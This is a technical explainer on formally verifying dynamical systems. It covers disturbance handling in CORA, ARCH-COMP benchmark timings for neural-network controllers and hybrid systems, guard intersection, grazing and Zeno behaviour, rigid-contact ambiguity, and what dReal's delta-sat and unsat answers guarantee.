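A disturbance w can vary over time, taking any value in a set W at each moment. In a linear system, its effect over one step is another zonotope. CORA maps the existing generators through the step, then appends the generators for the new disturbance. Each new generator has its own factor β, so the disturbance in one step does not restrict the disturbance in the next.

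For a constant disturbance, all steps would share one factor, so their effects can cancel. This is why a constant force can't build up the motion in the earlier oscillator example but a reversing one can. If the force lies within ±ε, the set has the single generator (2ε, 0) after the first half period. During the second half period, this generator becomes (-2ε, 0) and the force contributes (2ε, 0). These two generators share a factor and cancel if the force is constant, but they have separate factors if it can change, so the position can then lie anywhere within ±4ε.

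An analysis that assumes constant disturbances is sound for that model, but the model excludes disturbances that change over time, such as a force that reverses direction at well-chosen moments. Solvers that don't support varying disturbances can still handle the constant case by adding the disturbance w as a state variable with w' = 0. CORA has separate implementations for parameters that stay fixed and parameters that vary arbitrarily.

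The guarantee also depends on W being large enough for the real system. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues write in the *Manual* that CORA's 2026 version can fit such sets to measurements using a method called reachset conformance.

### The traffic benchmark

The competition's traffic benchmark asks for a proof that an automated car follows a planned path without a collision. The car has five state variables: steering angle δ, heading ψ, velocity v, and the coordinates sx and sy. They satisfy

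δ' = u₁ + w₁, ψ' = (v/l)·tan δ, v' = u₂ + w₂, sx' = v cos ψ, sy' = v sin ψ,

where l is the wheelbase. The controller computes the steering rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂ as

u = u_ref + K·(x + z - x_ref).

Here x is the car's state, x_ref is the planned state, z is the measurement error and K is a matrix that changes over time. The car's state and the planned state have five variables each, so the closed loop has ten. The disturbances can change the steering rate by up to 0.02 and the acceleration by up to 0.3 at any moment. The car must avoid obstacles and road boundaries, and the controller must stay within its limits.

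CORA used conservative linearization with steps of 0.005 s and zonotopes of order 20, which allows up to 200 generators in ten dimensions. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), CORA took 150 seconds, JuliaReach 168 and DynIbex 357. In the 2026 report, CORA took 152 seconds, JuliaReach 32 and DynIbex 573.

JuliaReach's 32 seconds are for a narrower version of the task. It does not support disturbances that vary over time, so it treated them as unknown constants in both years. Its proof therefore does not cover a gust that pushes the car first one way and then the other, which the benchmark allows.

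KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, took 27 seconds in 2025 but proved only that the controller stays within its limits. In 2026 its proof succeeded, but a software bug made the final check fail. Ariadne could not yet combine the disturbances with the piecewise-constant inputs.

### A neural network in the control loop

A trained policy usually acts at fixed intervals. It reads the state, computes an action, and holds this action until the next reading. Between readings the action is constant, so the plant (the system under control) follows an ordinary differential equation. A verification tool repeats three operations in every control period:

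1. It takes the end enclosure of the state at the sampling instant.
2. It computes a set that contains the network's output for every state in that enclosure.
3. It encloses the plant until the next sampling instant, holding each possible action constant. This usually takes several integration steps, each with its own full enclosure.

For the second operation, the tool passes the set through the network layer by layer. Each layer first applies a linear map and a shift, which are exact on zonotopes. It then applies an activation function to every neuron. A common choice is ReLU, which returns max(0, y). If y can lie anywhere in [-1, 1], then

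max(0, y) ∈ 0.5y + 0.25 + [-0.25, 0.25].

The error interval becomes a new generator. If y is certainly positive or certainly negative, ReLU is linear there and adds no error. A polynomial zonotope can also use a quadratic approximation, 0.5y + 0.5y² + 0.0625, whose error is at most 0.0625, a quarter of the linear approximation's bound.

A Taylor polynomial can poorly approximate even a smooth activation function. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(-y)) has singularities at ±πi, so its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |y| < π. In Xie and Alanwar's comparison of degree-10 approximations on [-4, 4], the Taylor polynomial is off by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval rather than one point, is off by at most 0.00044.

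The tool must also track how each action depends on the state. For example, if a controller for the plant x' = u reads x every 0.5 s and sets u = -x, each period halves the state, since x - 0.5x = 0.5x. Starting from x in [-1, 1], a tool that records only that u also lies in [-1, 1] computes x + 0.5u ∈ [-1.5, 1.5]. After ten periods its enclosure extends to about ±58, although the true states lie within ±0.001, because it includes cases where the controller pushes the state further from zero. If x and u are instead written with a shared factor α ∈ [-1, 1], as x = α and u = -α, then x + 0.5u is exactly 0.5α.

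This is the dependency problem from interval arithmetic, but here it hides the effect of feedback, which is the controller's purpose. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes with shared factors to preserve the dependence of the control input on the state. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, bounds the network's output by linear functions of its input and combines these bounds with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant.

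### Results from the neural-network competition

A separate category of the competition tests closed-loop systems with neural-network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) compares CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax on twelve benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The plants have two to twelve state variables, and the networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows proof times in seconds for a selection of the problems.

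| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | No proof |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
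| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | No proof | No proof | No proof |

The number of state variables does not predict well how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the twelve-variable quadrotor in 33 seconds, whereas no tool verified the four-variable docking problem. On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only from a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables.

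Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failures to the nonlinear safety condition, under which the permitted speed rises with the distance from the target. The starting set also leaves very little room for an enclosure to overestimate the reachable speeds. At its corner nearest the target, the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, a margin of less than 2%. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities. But the safety condition can't fully explain the failures, because CORA's enclosure grew out of control over the 40 simulated seconds while the simulations looked stable. The spacecraft's equations are linear, so most of this growth probably comes from bounding the network.

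Frequent control decisions also make verification harder. The cart-pole benchmark requires a controller to balance a pole for ten seconds with a new action every 0.02 s, so the tool has to pass a set through the network 500 times. CORA found a proof only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each variable, and the other tools found none.

The two navigation networks are the same size, but developers trained the first on individual states and the second on sets of states. Training on sets makes the second network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first. This suggests that developers who need a proof should plan for it during training.

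The tools can also show that a controller is unsafe. CORA first runs random simulations. If one violates the requirement, CORA encloses that run to confirm the violation, because the simulation might be wrong. JuliaReach also encloses its counterexamples, whereas CROWN-Reach relies on the simulation. All three found that the controller of a twelve-variable airplane model violates its requirement.

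The tool immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of holding each action, and under this assumption the single-pendulum controller fails. The other three tools proved the same controller safe with a new action every 0.05 s. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. The control period is part of the system, so a proof for one period does not apply to another.

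Between 2025 and 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same twelve benchmarks and hardware, and the tools solved nearly the same set of problems in both years. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, which cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14 and probably explains its gain on the traffic benchmark. CORA's quadrotor proof took 30 seconds in 2025. A fifth tool, NNV, which did not take part in 2026, needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds for the single pendulum.

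### When the world model is a neural network

In all these benchmarks, people wrote the plant's equations and only the controller was a network. A neural differential equation also uses a network for the plant, in the form x' = N(x), or x' = N(x, u) with actions. It has an exact flow like any other differential equation, so a validated integrator can enclose it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list neural differential equations among the systems NNV supports.

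If N has smooth activations, Taylor methods and conservative linearization apply directly, although the derivatives of a large network may be hard to bound tightly. A ReLU network has no second derivative where a neuron switches on, but the linear bounds from the previous section can replace the Lagrange remainder. Solutions still exist and are unique because the network is Lipschitz continuous.

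In the system x' = -2x + max(0, x), the controller is a single ReLU neuron, and x starts in [-1, 1]. On that interval, max(0, x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so x' ∈ -1.5x + [0, 0.5]. At both ends of the interval, x' points inwards, so x stays inside and the bound remains valid. After one time unit, the enclosure is [-0.224, 0.483], and the true range is [-0.136, 0.368]. The interval [0, 0.5] must be treated as a disturbance that varies over time, because the approximation error changes as x moves.

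Such an enclosure covers the exact solutions of the learned equation, which may differ from the numerical solutions that the developers fitted to data. Suppose the real system obeys x' = -x and the developers fit x' = ax to data recorded every 0.5 s, using one Euler step between measurements. The real state is multiplied by 0.607 over each interval, so training gives 1 + 0.5a = 0.607 and a = -0.787. The Euler simulation then matches the data perfectly, because the error in a cancels the truncation error of the Euler step. But the exact solution of the learned equation is multiplied by 0.675 over each interval, so a tight enclosure around it excludes the real trajectory.

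Many learned world models predict the next state directly, as x_{k+1} = F(x_k), rather than through a differential equation. A tool can still pass sets through F, as it does with a controller, and obtain sound bounds on all predicted states. The linearization method also works for such maps, and *Nonlinear Reachable Set Computation and Model Predictive Control for Safe Hypersonic Re-entry* (2024) states it in this form for spacecraft returning through the atmosphere. However, F does not describe what happens between predictions. If it places a ball at 5 m and then at 6 m, many continuous paths fit both values, so F does not determine whether the ball hit a wall in between.

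A discrete-time map may not match any differential equation. For example, the map F(x) = -0.5x moves every positive state to a negative one. In an equation x' = f(x) with one variable and unique solutions, a trajectory would have to cross 0 to do this, which it cannot do because 0 is a fixed point of F. To prove anything about the times between steps, the developer has to add an assumption, such as a maximum speed.

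Proofs about a discrete model are easier to extend to continuous time if the model comes from a known differential equation. Xie and Alanwar verify closed loops in which each step of the plant is one fourth-order Runge–Kutta step, and state that their proofs concern this map. A bound on the difference between the map and the exact flow, together with an enclosure of all the states within each step, would extend the proofs to continuous time. Both need the function f, which a directly learned F does not provide.

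The neural-network competition also uses Euler's method to define a discrete version of each continuous benchmark. A proof for that version covers the Euler simulation, including any energy that the simulation wrongly adds. If a policy is safe only because of such an error, the proof will still succeed.

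## What happens to an enclosure at contacts, impacts and mode switches?

The methods described so far need a differential equation that varies smoothly with the state. Contact breaks this assumption, because the velocity of a ball reverses almost instantly when it hits a wall. A thermostat breaks it too, because the equation itself changes when the heater switches on. A hybrid automaton describes such systems by combining differential equations with discrete jumps. It consists of:

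- modes, each with its own differential equation
- an invariant for each mode, which is the region where its equation applies
- guards, which are the conditions on the state under which the system may jump
- resets, which give the new state after a jump.

A bouncing ball needs only one mode. With height y and velocity v, its equations are y' = v and v' = -9.81, and its invariant is y ≥ 0. The guard is y = 0 with v < 0, and the reset replaces v with -0.8v, so the ball keeps 80% of its speed.

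*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) uses a definition in which a state inside a guard may jump at once or stay in its mode until it leaves the invariant. An enclosure has to cover both possibilities. The ball must jump at once, because otherwise it would fall through the floor.

### The thin wall again

In the tunneling example, a ball at 100 m/s moved from 5 m to 6 m in one step of 0.01 s and passed through a wall between 5.4 m and 5.5 m. The full enclosure of its position is

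5 + [0, 0.01]·100 = [5, 6].

This interval overlaps the wall, and it would do so however thin the wall was.

The overlap shows only that contact is possible. To prove that it happens, the solver uses the position where the ball would end the step without a wall, 6 m. The ball moves continuously, so it must reach the front face at 5.4 m first. Solving 5 + 100t = 5.4 gives the time of impact, 0.004 s. With the same reset as before, the ball then flies back at 80 m/s for the remaining 0.006 s and ends the step at 4.92 m.

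An enclosure can overlap a surface that the trajectory never reaches, which causes a false alarm. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards at 10 m/s under a ceiling 5.2 m above the starting point. Gravity turns the ball back at 5.10 m. In a single step of one second, the velocity lies between 0.19 and 10 m/s, so the simplest enclosure of the height over the whole step is [0, 10] m, which overlaps the ceiling. With steps of 0.2 s, one enclosure still reaches 5.29 m. With steps of 0.1 s, none exceeds 5.15 m, so there is no false alarm.

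In a hybrid system, a false alarm also creates extra work, because a solver that can't rule out the bounce has to follow the states it would produce as a second set, which may later meet other guards.

### Intersecting a flowpipe with a guard

Most tools handle a jump in four steps:

1. They compute the flowpipe in the current mode until it has left the invariant, and find the segments that overlap the guard.
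2. They enclose the part of each segment that lies inside the guard.
3. They apply the reset to these parts.
4. They merge the results into one starting set for the next mode.

The bouncing ball, dropped from a height between 0.9 m and 1.1 m, lands between 0.428 s and 0.474 s, so with steps of 0.01 s, six segments overlap the floor. Following each one separately would give six starting sets. If each of them again produced six, there would be more than ten million after nine bounces. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) gives the amount of computation as the difficulty with treating every piece separately. Merging the pieces leaves one set, with upward speeds between 3.36 and 3.72 m/s.

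The tools merge the states where the balls land, not at a common moment. At 0.45 s, some of the balls are still falling at 4.41 m/s and the others are rising at between 3.15 and 3.53 m/s. A convex set around them would also include every velocity between those of the two groups, which no ball has. Merging at the floor avoids this but leaves the landing time uncertain by 0.045 s, which can cause trouble later if, for example, the ball has to avoid a moving obstacle.

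### Three ways to compute the intersection

Flow* starts with domain contraction, which discards the starting states and times in a Taylor model's domain that can't lead to the guard. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, give an example with one starting variable x₀ in [-1, 0.01] and t in [0, 0.8]:

x₁ = -5x₀ + x₀t + [-0.1, 0.1]

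x₂ = x₀t - t² + [-0.1, 0.1].

The guard is x₁ ≤ x₂. Substituting the polynomials gives t² ≤ 5x₀ + 0.2. Since x₀ is at most 0.01, t is at most 0.5. Since t² is at least 0, x₀ is at least -0.04. (The published bound is -0.4, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The polynomials stay the same, but their domain is now much smaller. The new domain is still a box, and a third of its (x₀, t) pairs do not satisfy the guard.

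To remove more of the excess, Flow* can enclose the segment in a simpler shape, such as a zonotope or a polytope with fixed face directions. It intersects this shape with the guard and converts the result back into a Taylor model. This loses the curvature of the set and its dependence on the original starting state. On the benchmarks with guards, intersections took from about a quarter to just over half of the total time. A bouncing ball without air resistance took 0.8 seconds in all, while a nine-mode model of glucose control in diabetic patients took 2,138 seconds.

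Cutting one of CORA's zonotopes with a guard usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) note in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there is also no best zonotope enclosing the result. For example, cutting a square along its diagonal leaves a triangle, which fits inside three different parallelograms. Each has twice the triangle's area, and none contains another.

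CORA can store the triangle exactly as the intersection of two of these parallelograms, called a zonotope bundle. It can also use constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations between the factors β. For curved guards, a polynomial version of these sets represents the intersection exactly as a single set. *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Tang and Althoff, 2023) presents another intersection method, designed to scale to robot contact.

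Ariadne computes the crossing time as a function of the starting state. Collins, Geretti and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne*, describe how it solves for this function with an interval version of Newton's method. For the falling ball, the height is h - 4.905t², where h is the starting height. The solver guesses that all impacts occur near 0.45 s and within [0.42, 0.48]. During that window, the falling speed lies in [4.12, 4.71], so one Newton step gives

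γ(h) ∈ 0.45 + (h - 0.9933)/[4.12, 4.71].

For h between 0.9 and 1.1, this lies within [0.427, 0.476]. That range is inside the guessed window, which proves that each ball crosses the floor exactly once in that time. Ariadne then composes the flow with the reset. This method loses the least information on a clean crossing because a single function covers all the impacts and gives each ball's landing time.

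A guard can tighten an enclosure, because a set that crosses a thin surface loses its spread along the direction of motion. In the competition's benchmark of two coupled Van der Pol oscillators, CORA's developers added two artificial guards across the flow because the enclosure would have grown uncontrollably without them.

### Grazing contact

Newton's method divides by the rate at which the state approaches the guard. If a trajectory only touches the guard, this rate is zero at the moment of contact. The interval of possible rates then contains zero, so the step fails.

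The problem is partly physical. Suppose a ball would rise 0.1 mm above the ceiling if the ceiling were not there. It hits the ceiling at 0.044 m/s, and the bounce changes its velocity by 0.08 m/s. A ball that peaks just below the ceiling does not bounce, so a 0.1 mm difference in peak height becomes a 0.08 m/s difference in velocity. In general, a small difference δ grows to a multiple of √δ, so ten known decimal places become about five. The derivative of the outcome with respect to the starting state is infinite at the grazing point, so Lohner's method has no finite matrix to work with.

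A solver can still split the starting set into states that certainly miss the switching surface, states that certainly cross it, and a thin strip of states it can't classify. It has to follow both outcomes for the strip.

### Results on the hybrid benchmarks

The ARCH competition tests near-grazing on the Lotka–Volterra equations, a model of predators and prey:

x' = 3x - 3xy, y' = xy - y.

The guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around the equilibrium (1, 1). Starting from x = 1.3 ± 0.012 and y = 1, the trajectories make about one revolution. All of them cross the lower part of the circle, but near the top some cross and others narrowly miss. Each tool has to find final sets for trajectories that crossed the circle twice and for those that crossed it four times, and keep the area of the box around all final states below 0.01.

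The rendezvous benchmark tests a wide guard. A spacecraft approaches a station, changes controller 100 m away, and may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes. After an abort it drifts without control and must not hit the station. The table gives running times from Geretti and colleagues (2025, 2026).

| Tool | Lotka–Volterra, seconds (2025 / 2026) | Final area, 2026 | Rendezvous, seconds (2025 / 2026) |
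|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ariadne | 96 / 81 | 0.00025 | Did not finish |
| CORA | 8.8 / 9.6 | 0.0089 | 35 / 37 |
| DynIbex | 23 / 21 | 0.00065 | 147 / 141 |
| JuliaReach | 1.2 / 1.6 | 0.00009 | 110 / 61 |

CORA only just met the area limit, with a box about a hundred times larger than JuliaReach's. KeYmaera X proved that a certain quantity stays constant forever from any positive starting state, but not how often trajectories cross the circle. The benchmark is easier than a real impact. Because the equations are the same on both sides of the circle and the reset changes nothing, near-grazing makes the crossings hard to count but does not amplify differences between trajectories.

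Ariadne's failure on the rendezvous shows why merging matters. The guard has a simple shape, but a new branch can start at any moment in a 30-minute window, and Ariadne had no way to recombine the branches. The window contains 600 segments at the 0.05-minute step that CORA used during the final approach. JuliaReach clustered the segments and enclosed positions and velocities separately.

Mode switches at known times are much easier to handle, because every state in the enclosure switches at the same moment. For a power grid that loses a generator connection at 0.1 s and regains it at 0.13 s, Geretti and colleagues recommend three ordinary runs in sequence instead of a hybrid analysis.

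### Several contacts at once

If a four-legged robot lands almost flat, its feet can touch down in 24 different orders. If any foot might also miss the ground during the step, there are 65 possible sequences. A sound solver has to follow every sequence it can't exclude, and the number of branches multiplies with each landing.

*Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) proposes a more compact way to store the branches. A hybrid zonotope has some factors that can only be -1 or 1, and N such factors represent up to 2ᴺ separate pieces. The method gives exact reachable sets for certain discrete-time models, which don't cover the states between steps. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (Xie, Zhang and Alanwar, 2025) combines these two-valued factors with polynomial generators to represent curved pieces. Even with compact storage, checking such a set against an unsafe region can still require a search through the combinations.

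### Infinitely many impacts

A ball dropped from 1 m that keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce makes infinitely many bounces in 4.06 s, because each flight lasts 0.8 times as long as the one before. This is called Zeno behaviour. A solver that processes the bounces one at a time reaches 4.01 s after 20 bounces and never gets past 4.06 s. *Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (2024) gives a simple example in which x grows at rate a while y falls at rate b. When y reaches 0, the reset sets y to cx and x to 0. Each interval between later jumps is ca/b times the previous one, so infinitely many jumps occur in finite time if ca < b.

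*Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras* (2026) generalizes this kind of comparison. It relates a hybrid system to a countdown that falls at a constant rate and restarts at each jump from λ times its previous starting value. If λ is below 1, the total time is finite.

The remedy is to stop following individual jumps and enclose all the remaining ones together. After 20 bounces, the ball leaves the floor at 0.051 m/s. It can never again exceed that speed or rise above 0.13 mm, so one small box contains all its later states. The box must also contain the limit, a ball at rest, which no finite number of jumps reaches. *Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) defines safe reachable sets that include such limit points. Continuing past the limit requires an extra rule in the model, and *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (2015) continues the solution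 from its limit set.

### Stiff springs and forces that are not smooth

A simulator can avoid jumps in velocity by modelling the wall as a stiff spring, which pushes back in proportion to how far the ball has sunk in. For a 1 kg ball and a spring of 1,000,000 N/m, the contact lasts 3.1 ms. The simple containment test from stage one allows steps of at most about 1 ms, so a bounce takes at least four steps. A stiffer spring shortens the contact and the permitted step by the same factor, so the number of steps per bounce stays the same. But an object resting on the original spring needs at least 1,000 steps per simulated second, and a spring 100 times as stiff needs ten times as many.

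The spring force still has a kink at first touch, so high-order Taylor remainders fail on any step that covers that point. If the spring also has damping, the force jumps there. Tang and Althoff identified a damping of 171 N·s/m for one robot, which gives a jump of 34 N at an approach speed of 0.2 m/s.

When trajectories cross the switching surface cleanly, a solver can enclose the time of the event and use a smooth equation on each side. Otherwise, it can use a differential inclusion, as CAPD does for unknown disturbances. For example, a block sliding to a halt on a rough floor has v' = -5 for v > 0 and v' = 5 for v < 0. At v = 0, the inclusion allows any v' in [-5, 5], including 0, so the block can remain at rest.

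This keeps the method sound, but plain interval evaluation can make the enclosure very wide. Once the interval for v contains 0, both ends can move outwards at 5 m/s², so after one second the enclosure of a stationary block has grown to about ±5 m/s. The solver can avoid this by checking the direction of the force at each end of the interval. Friction pushes inwards at both ends, so the state can't leave the interval.

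### When rigid contact has no unique outcome

Validated integration normally proves that a solution exists, is unique and lies in the enclosure. For rigid bodies with friction, the first two statements can be false. Let N be the force with which the floor pushes on a sliding rod, and let a be the upward acceleration of the rod's tip. The equations of motion give

a = q + pN,

where p and q depend on the current position and velocity. The floor can only push, so N ≥ 0. The tip can't enter the floor, so a ≥ 0. The floor pushes only while the tip stays in contact, so N or a must be zero.

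If p is positive, exactly one N satisfies these rules. But friction grows with N, and on a very rough floor it can rotate the tip downwards faster than N pushes the tip up, which makes p negative. For q > 0, the tip can then either lift off with N = 0 or stay on the floor with N = q/|p|. For q < 0, no finite force satisfies the rules. This is the Painlevé paradox, which Paul Painlevé described in 1895. For a uniform thin rod, it requires a friction coefficient above 4/3.

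Simultaneous impacts are ambiguous even without friction. Suppose a ball moving at 1 m/s hits two identical balls at rest and touching each other. If the impacts happen one after the other, the third ball leaves at 1 m/s and the other two end at rest. If the two resting balls move as one body, they leave at 2/3 m/s and the first rebounds at 1/3 m/s. Both outcomes conserve momentum and energy, and the rigid-body model does not determine which is right.

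Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, note that simultaneous impacts are common in robotics. They model an impact as a differential inclusion whose solutions give the possible velocities afterwards, and prove that the impact always ends. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) extends this to a single model of both impacts and continuous motion.

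A validated solver could in principle enclose all solutions of such a model. But the set of outcomes is often not convex, so a convex enclosure also includes impossible outcomes. In the example with three balls, the midpoint between the two outcomes has a sixth less energy than either.

### Contact tasks on real robots

Tang and Althoff's 2024 experiments tested the methods on hardware. Two robot arms, each with three joints, press down on a wooden board and then lift off. The model has two modes, contact and no contact, with linear equations and five state variables. The contact spring is about 90 times as stiff as the controller.

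Tang and Althoff fitted the model to ten recordings of one robot, made at impact speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. They chose the smallest disturbance sets, including one for the reset, for which the enclosures contain all the measurements. CORA's enclosures then also contained every measurement at three intermediate speeds not used in the fit. At 0.25 m/s, some measurements fell outside the enclosures because the impact tilted the robot's mounting. Adding one recording at that speed to the fit fixed this. With one recording from the second robot, the model also covered most of that robot's measurements, but some positions fell outside by up to 0.2 mm.

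The force bounds are wide. In the model tuned for force, measurement error alone accounts for about ±89 N, against an example safety limit of 300 N. A proof about this model applies to the robot only as far as the recordings represent the robot's behaviour, as the tilted mounting shows.

*Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015) used Ariadne to study how control settings and measurement errors affect the safety of an automatic surgical puncture. Liu and Althoff compute reachable sets while a robot is running to check that its contact forces on a person stay within limits. If the check fails, the robot does not execute the next motion.

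Walking robots are much larger systems. A typical quadruped with twelve joints has 36 state variables, and its feet alone allow 16 contact combinations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions* (Borquez, Peng and colleagues) describes safety guarantees for nonlinear hybrid systems as still challenging. Its method extends Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which usually approximates the set of safe states on a grid and so does not by itself give a rigorous enclosure.

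## What does a delta-complete answer from dReal guarantee?

A flowpipe tool has to follow every sequence of contacts that it can't rule out. A logic solver can instead take one formula that describes all the sequences and search for a trajectory that satisfies it. dReal, which Sicun Gao, Soonho Kong and Edmund Clarke developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. SMT solvers decide whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula, and most return "sat" or "unsat". dReal returns "unsat" or "delta-sat", and only "unsat" is an exact statement about the original formula.

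### Why no solver can always be exact

An exact algorithm exists for formulas that contain only polynomials, but it is very slow. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly on every input. Since sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is a whole number, a formula can use this condition to restrict the solutions of a polynomial equation to whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such solutions exist.

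Restricting the variables to bounded ranges does not by itself make formulas with sine decidable. For x between 0 and 1, sin(π/x) = 0 holds exactly when 1/x is a whole number, so a bounded range can still encode infinitely many whole numbers. The same difficulty arises for formulas with differential equations, because sine solves the oscillator equation x'' = -x.

Numerical methods face a related obstacle, because no finite number of digits can prove that a number is zero, although computing enough digits will show that a nonzero number isn't. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, change the question so that the solver never has to decide whether a value is exactly zero.

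### The weakened formula

Choose a small positive number δ and write every condition in the formula as t ≥ 0, t > 0 or t = 0. The delta-weakening replaces these conditions with t ≥ -δ, t > -δ and |t| ≤ δ. A delta-complete solver always stops with one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "delta-sat": the weakened formula has a solution.

Every solution of the original formula also satisfies the weakened formula. If only the weakened formula has a solution, "unsat" and "delta-sat" are both correct, and the solver may return either.

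The condition x² + 0.0005 ≤ 0 has no real solution. Its weakened form is x² + 0.0005 ≤ δ. With δ = 0.001, any x between -0.022 and 0.022 satisfies the weakened condition, so the solver may answer delta-sat. With δ = 0.0001, x² would have to be at most -0.0004, which is impossible, so the solver must answer unsat.

A solver may also prove more than δ-completeness requires. For x in [-1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x² + 0.0005 in [0.0005, 1.0005], which excludes 0, so a solver that uses it can answer unsat at once, even with δ = 0.001.

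The tolerance applies to the value of each expression, not to the variables. With δ = 0.001, the weakened form of x⁴ = 0 accepts every x between about −0.178 and 0.178. Rewriting a condition can also change the permitted answers. Multiplying the example by 1,000 gives 1000x² + 0.5 ≤ 0, which still has no solutions, but now dReal must answer unsat at δ = 0.001. For the same reason, a tolerance of 0.001 on a distance is a millimetre in a model that uses metres and a metre in one that uses kilometres.

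Along with delta-sat, dReal can return a small box of values. Its documentation gives the example sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with all three variables between 0 and 10. The solver returns x ≈ 1.247, y ≈ 8.929 and z ≈ 0.068, each as an interval less than 0.001 wide. This equation has exact solutions near those values, but in general the box may contain no exact solution.

### Asking for the bad state

For a safety proof, the formula must state that the system reaches a bad state. An unsat answer then means the model is safe, with no δ tolerance. A delta-sat answer means the model is unsafe or would be if the conditions changed by at most δ, so the answer may be a false alarm.

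Take the ball thrown upwards at 10 m/s, which peaks at 5.09684 m. The formula asks for a time t between 0 and 2 s with

10t - 4.905t² ≥ c,

where c is the height of the ceiling. For a ceiling at 5.2 m and δ = 0.001, the solver must answer unsat, because the ball misses the ceiling by 10 cm. For a ceiling at 5.097 m, the gap is only 0.16 mm and delta-sat is allowed. Lowering δ to 0.0001 forces unsat again.

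The opposite encoding, in which the formula states that the peak is below the ceiling, is unsafe. Suppose the ceiling is at 5.0965 m, so the ball hits it. With δ = 0.001, the weakened formula is still true, and the solver answers delta-sat. A user who read this as proof that the ball misses the ceiling would be wrong.

Gao, Avigad and Clarke argue that even a false alarm is useful, because a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. Their argument is convincing when δ is smaller than the real uncertainties, such as a millimetre in the height of a ceiling. It is weaker for a long sequence of motions, because the slack applies separately to each motion. In a weakened bouncing-ball model, each flight may end with a velocity wrong by δ, so the ball can gain a little energy every time, which a real ball would not.

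If dReal returns delta-sat, the user can try a smaller δ. As δ shrinks, dReal will eventually return unsat if the bad state is out of reach by some positive margin. If the margin is zero, it may never return unsat. For example, no x satisfies x² < 0, but x = 0 satisfies x² < δ for every positive δ.

### Prune and branch

dReal combines a Boolean search with interval constraint propagation. A Boolean solver handles the "and" and "or" structure and proposes a set of conditions that would make the whole formula true, for example that the ball is in its falling mode and has reached the floor. Interval constraint propagation then checks whether the variables can satisfy all of these conditions together. If they can't, the Boolean solver proposes another set.

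The solver starts from a box that contains all permitted values and prunes the parts that can't contain a solution. In an example from Gao, Avigad and Clarke, the condition is x - y² = 0, with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were in [2, 4], then x - y² would lie in [1, 2] - [4, 16] = [-15, -2], which does not contain zero, so the solver can reduce the range of y to [0, 2]. Solving for y = √x reduces it further, to [1, 1.415].

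When pruning stops making progress, the solver branches by cutting the box in two, then prunes each half. It returns unsat if it eliminates every box and delta-sat if a sufficiently small box survives.

A pruning operation must never enlarge the box or discard a true solution, and it must return an empty box if interval arithmetic rules out a solution in what remains. Gao, Avigad and Clarke state that these requirements are necessary and sufficient for delta-completeness, but their theorem needs one more condition. Suppose the interval version of x² + 1 always returned [-1000, 1000]. This range contains every true value on [-1, 1], so the solver could leave every box unchanged and still meet the requirements. It would then report delta-sat, although x² + 1 is never below 1.

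In *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) add the missing condition that the computed range must narrow as the box shrinks, at least until it is about δ wide. They credit Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle with pointing out the difficulty. The unsat answer does not depend on this condition, because unsat requires only that pruning never discards a solution.

### Differential equations as pruning operators

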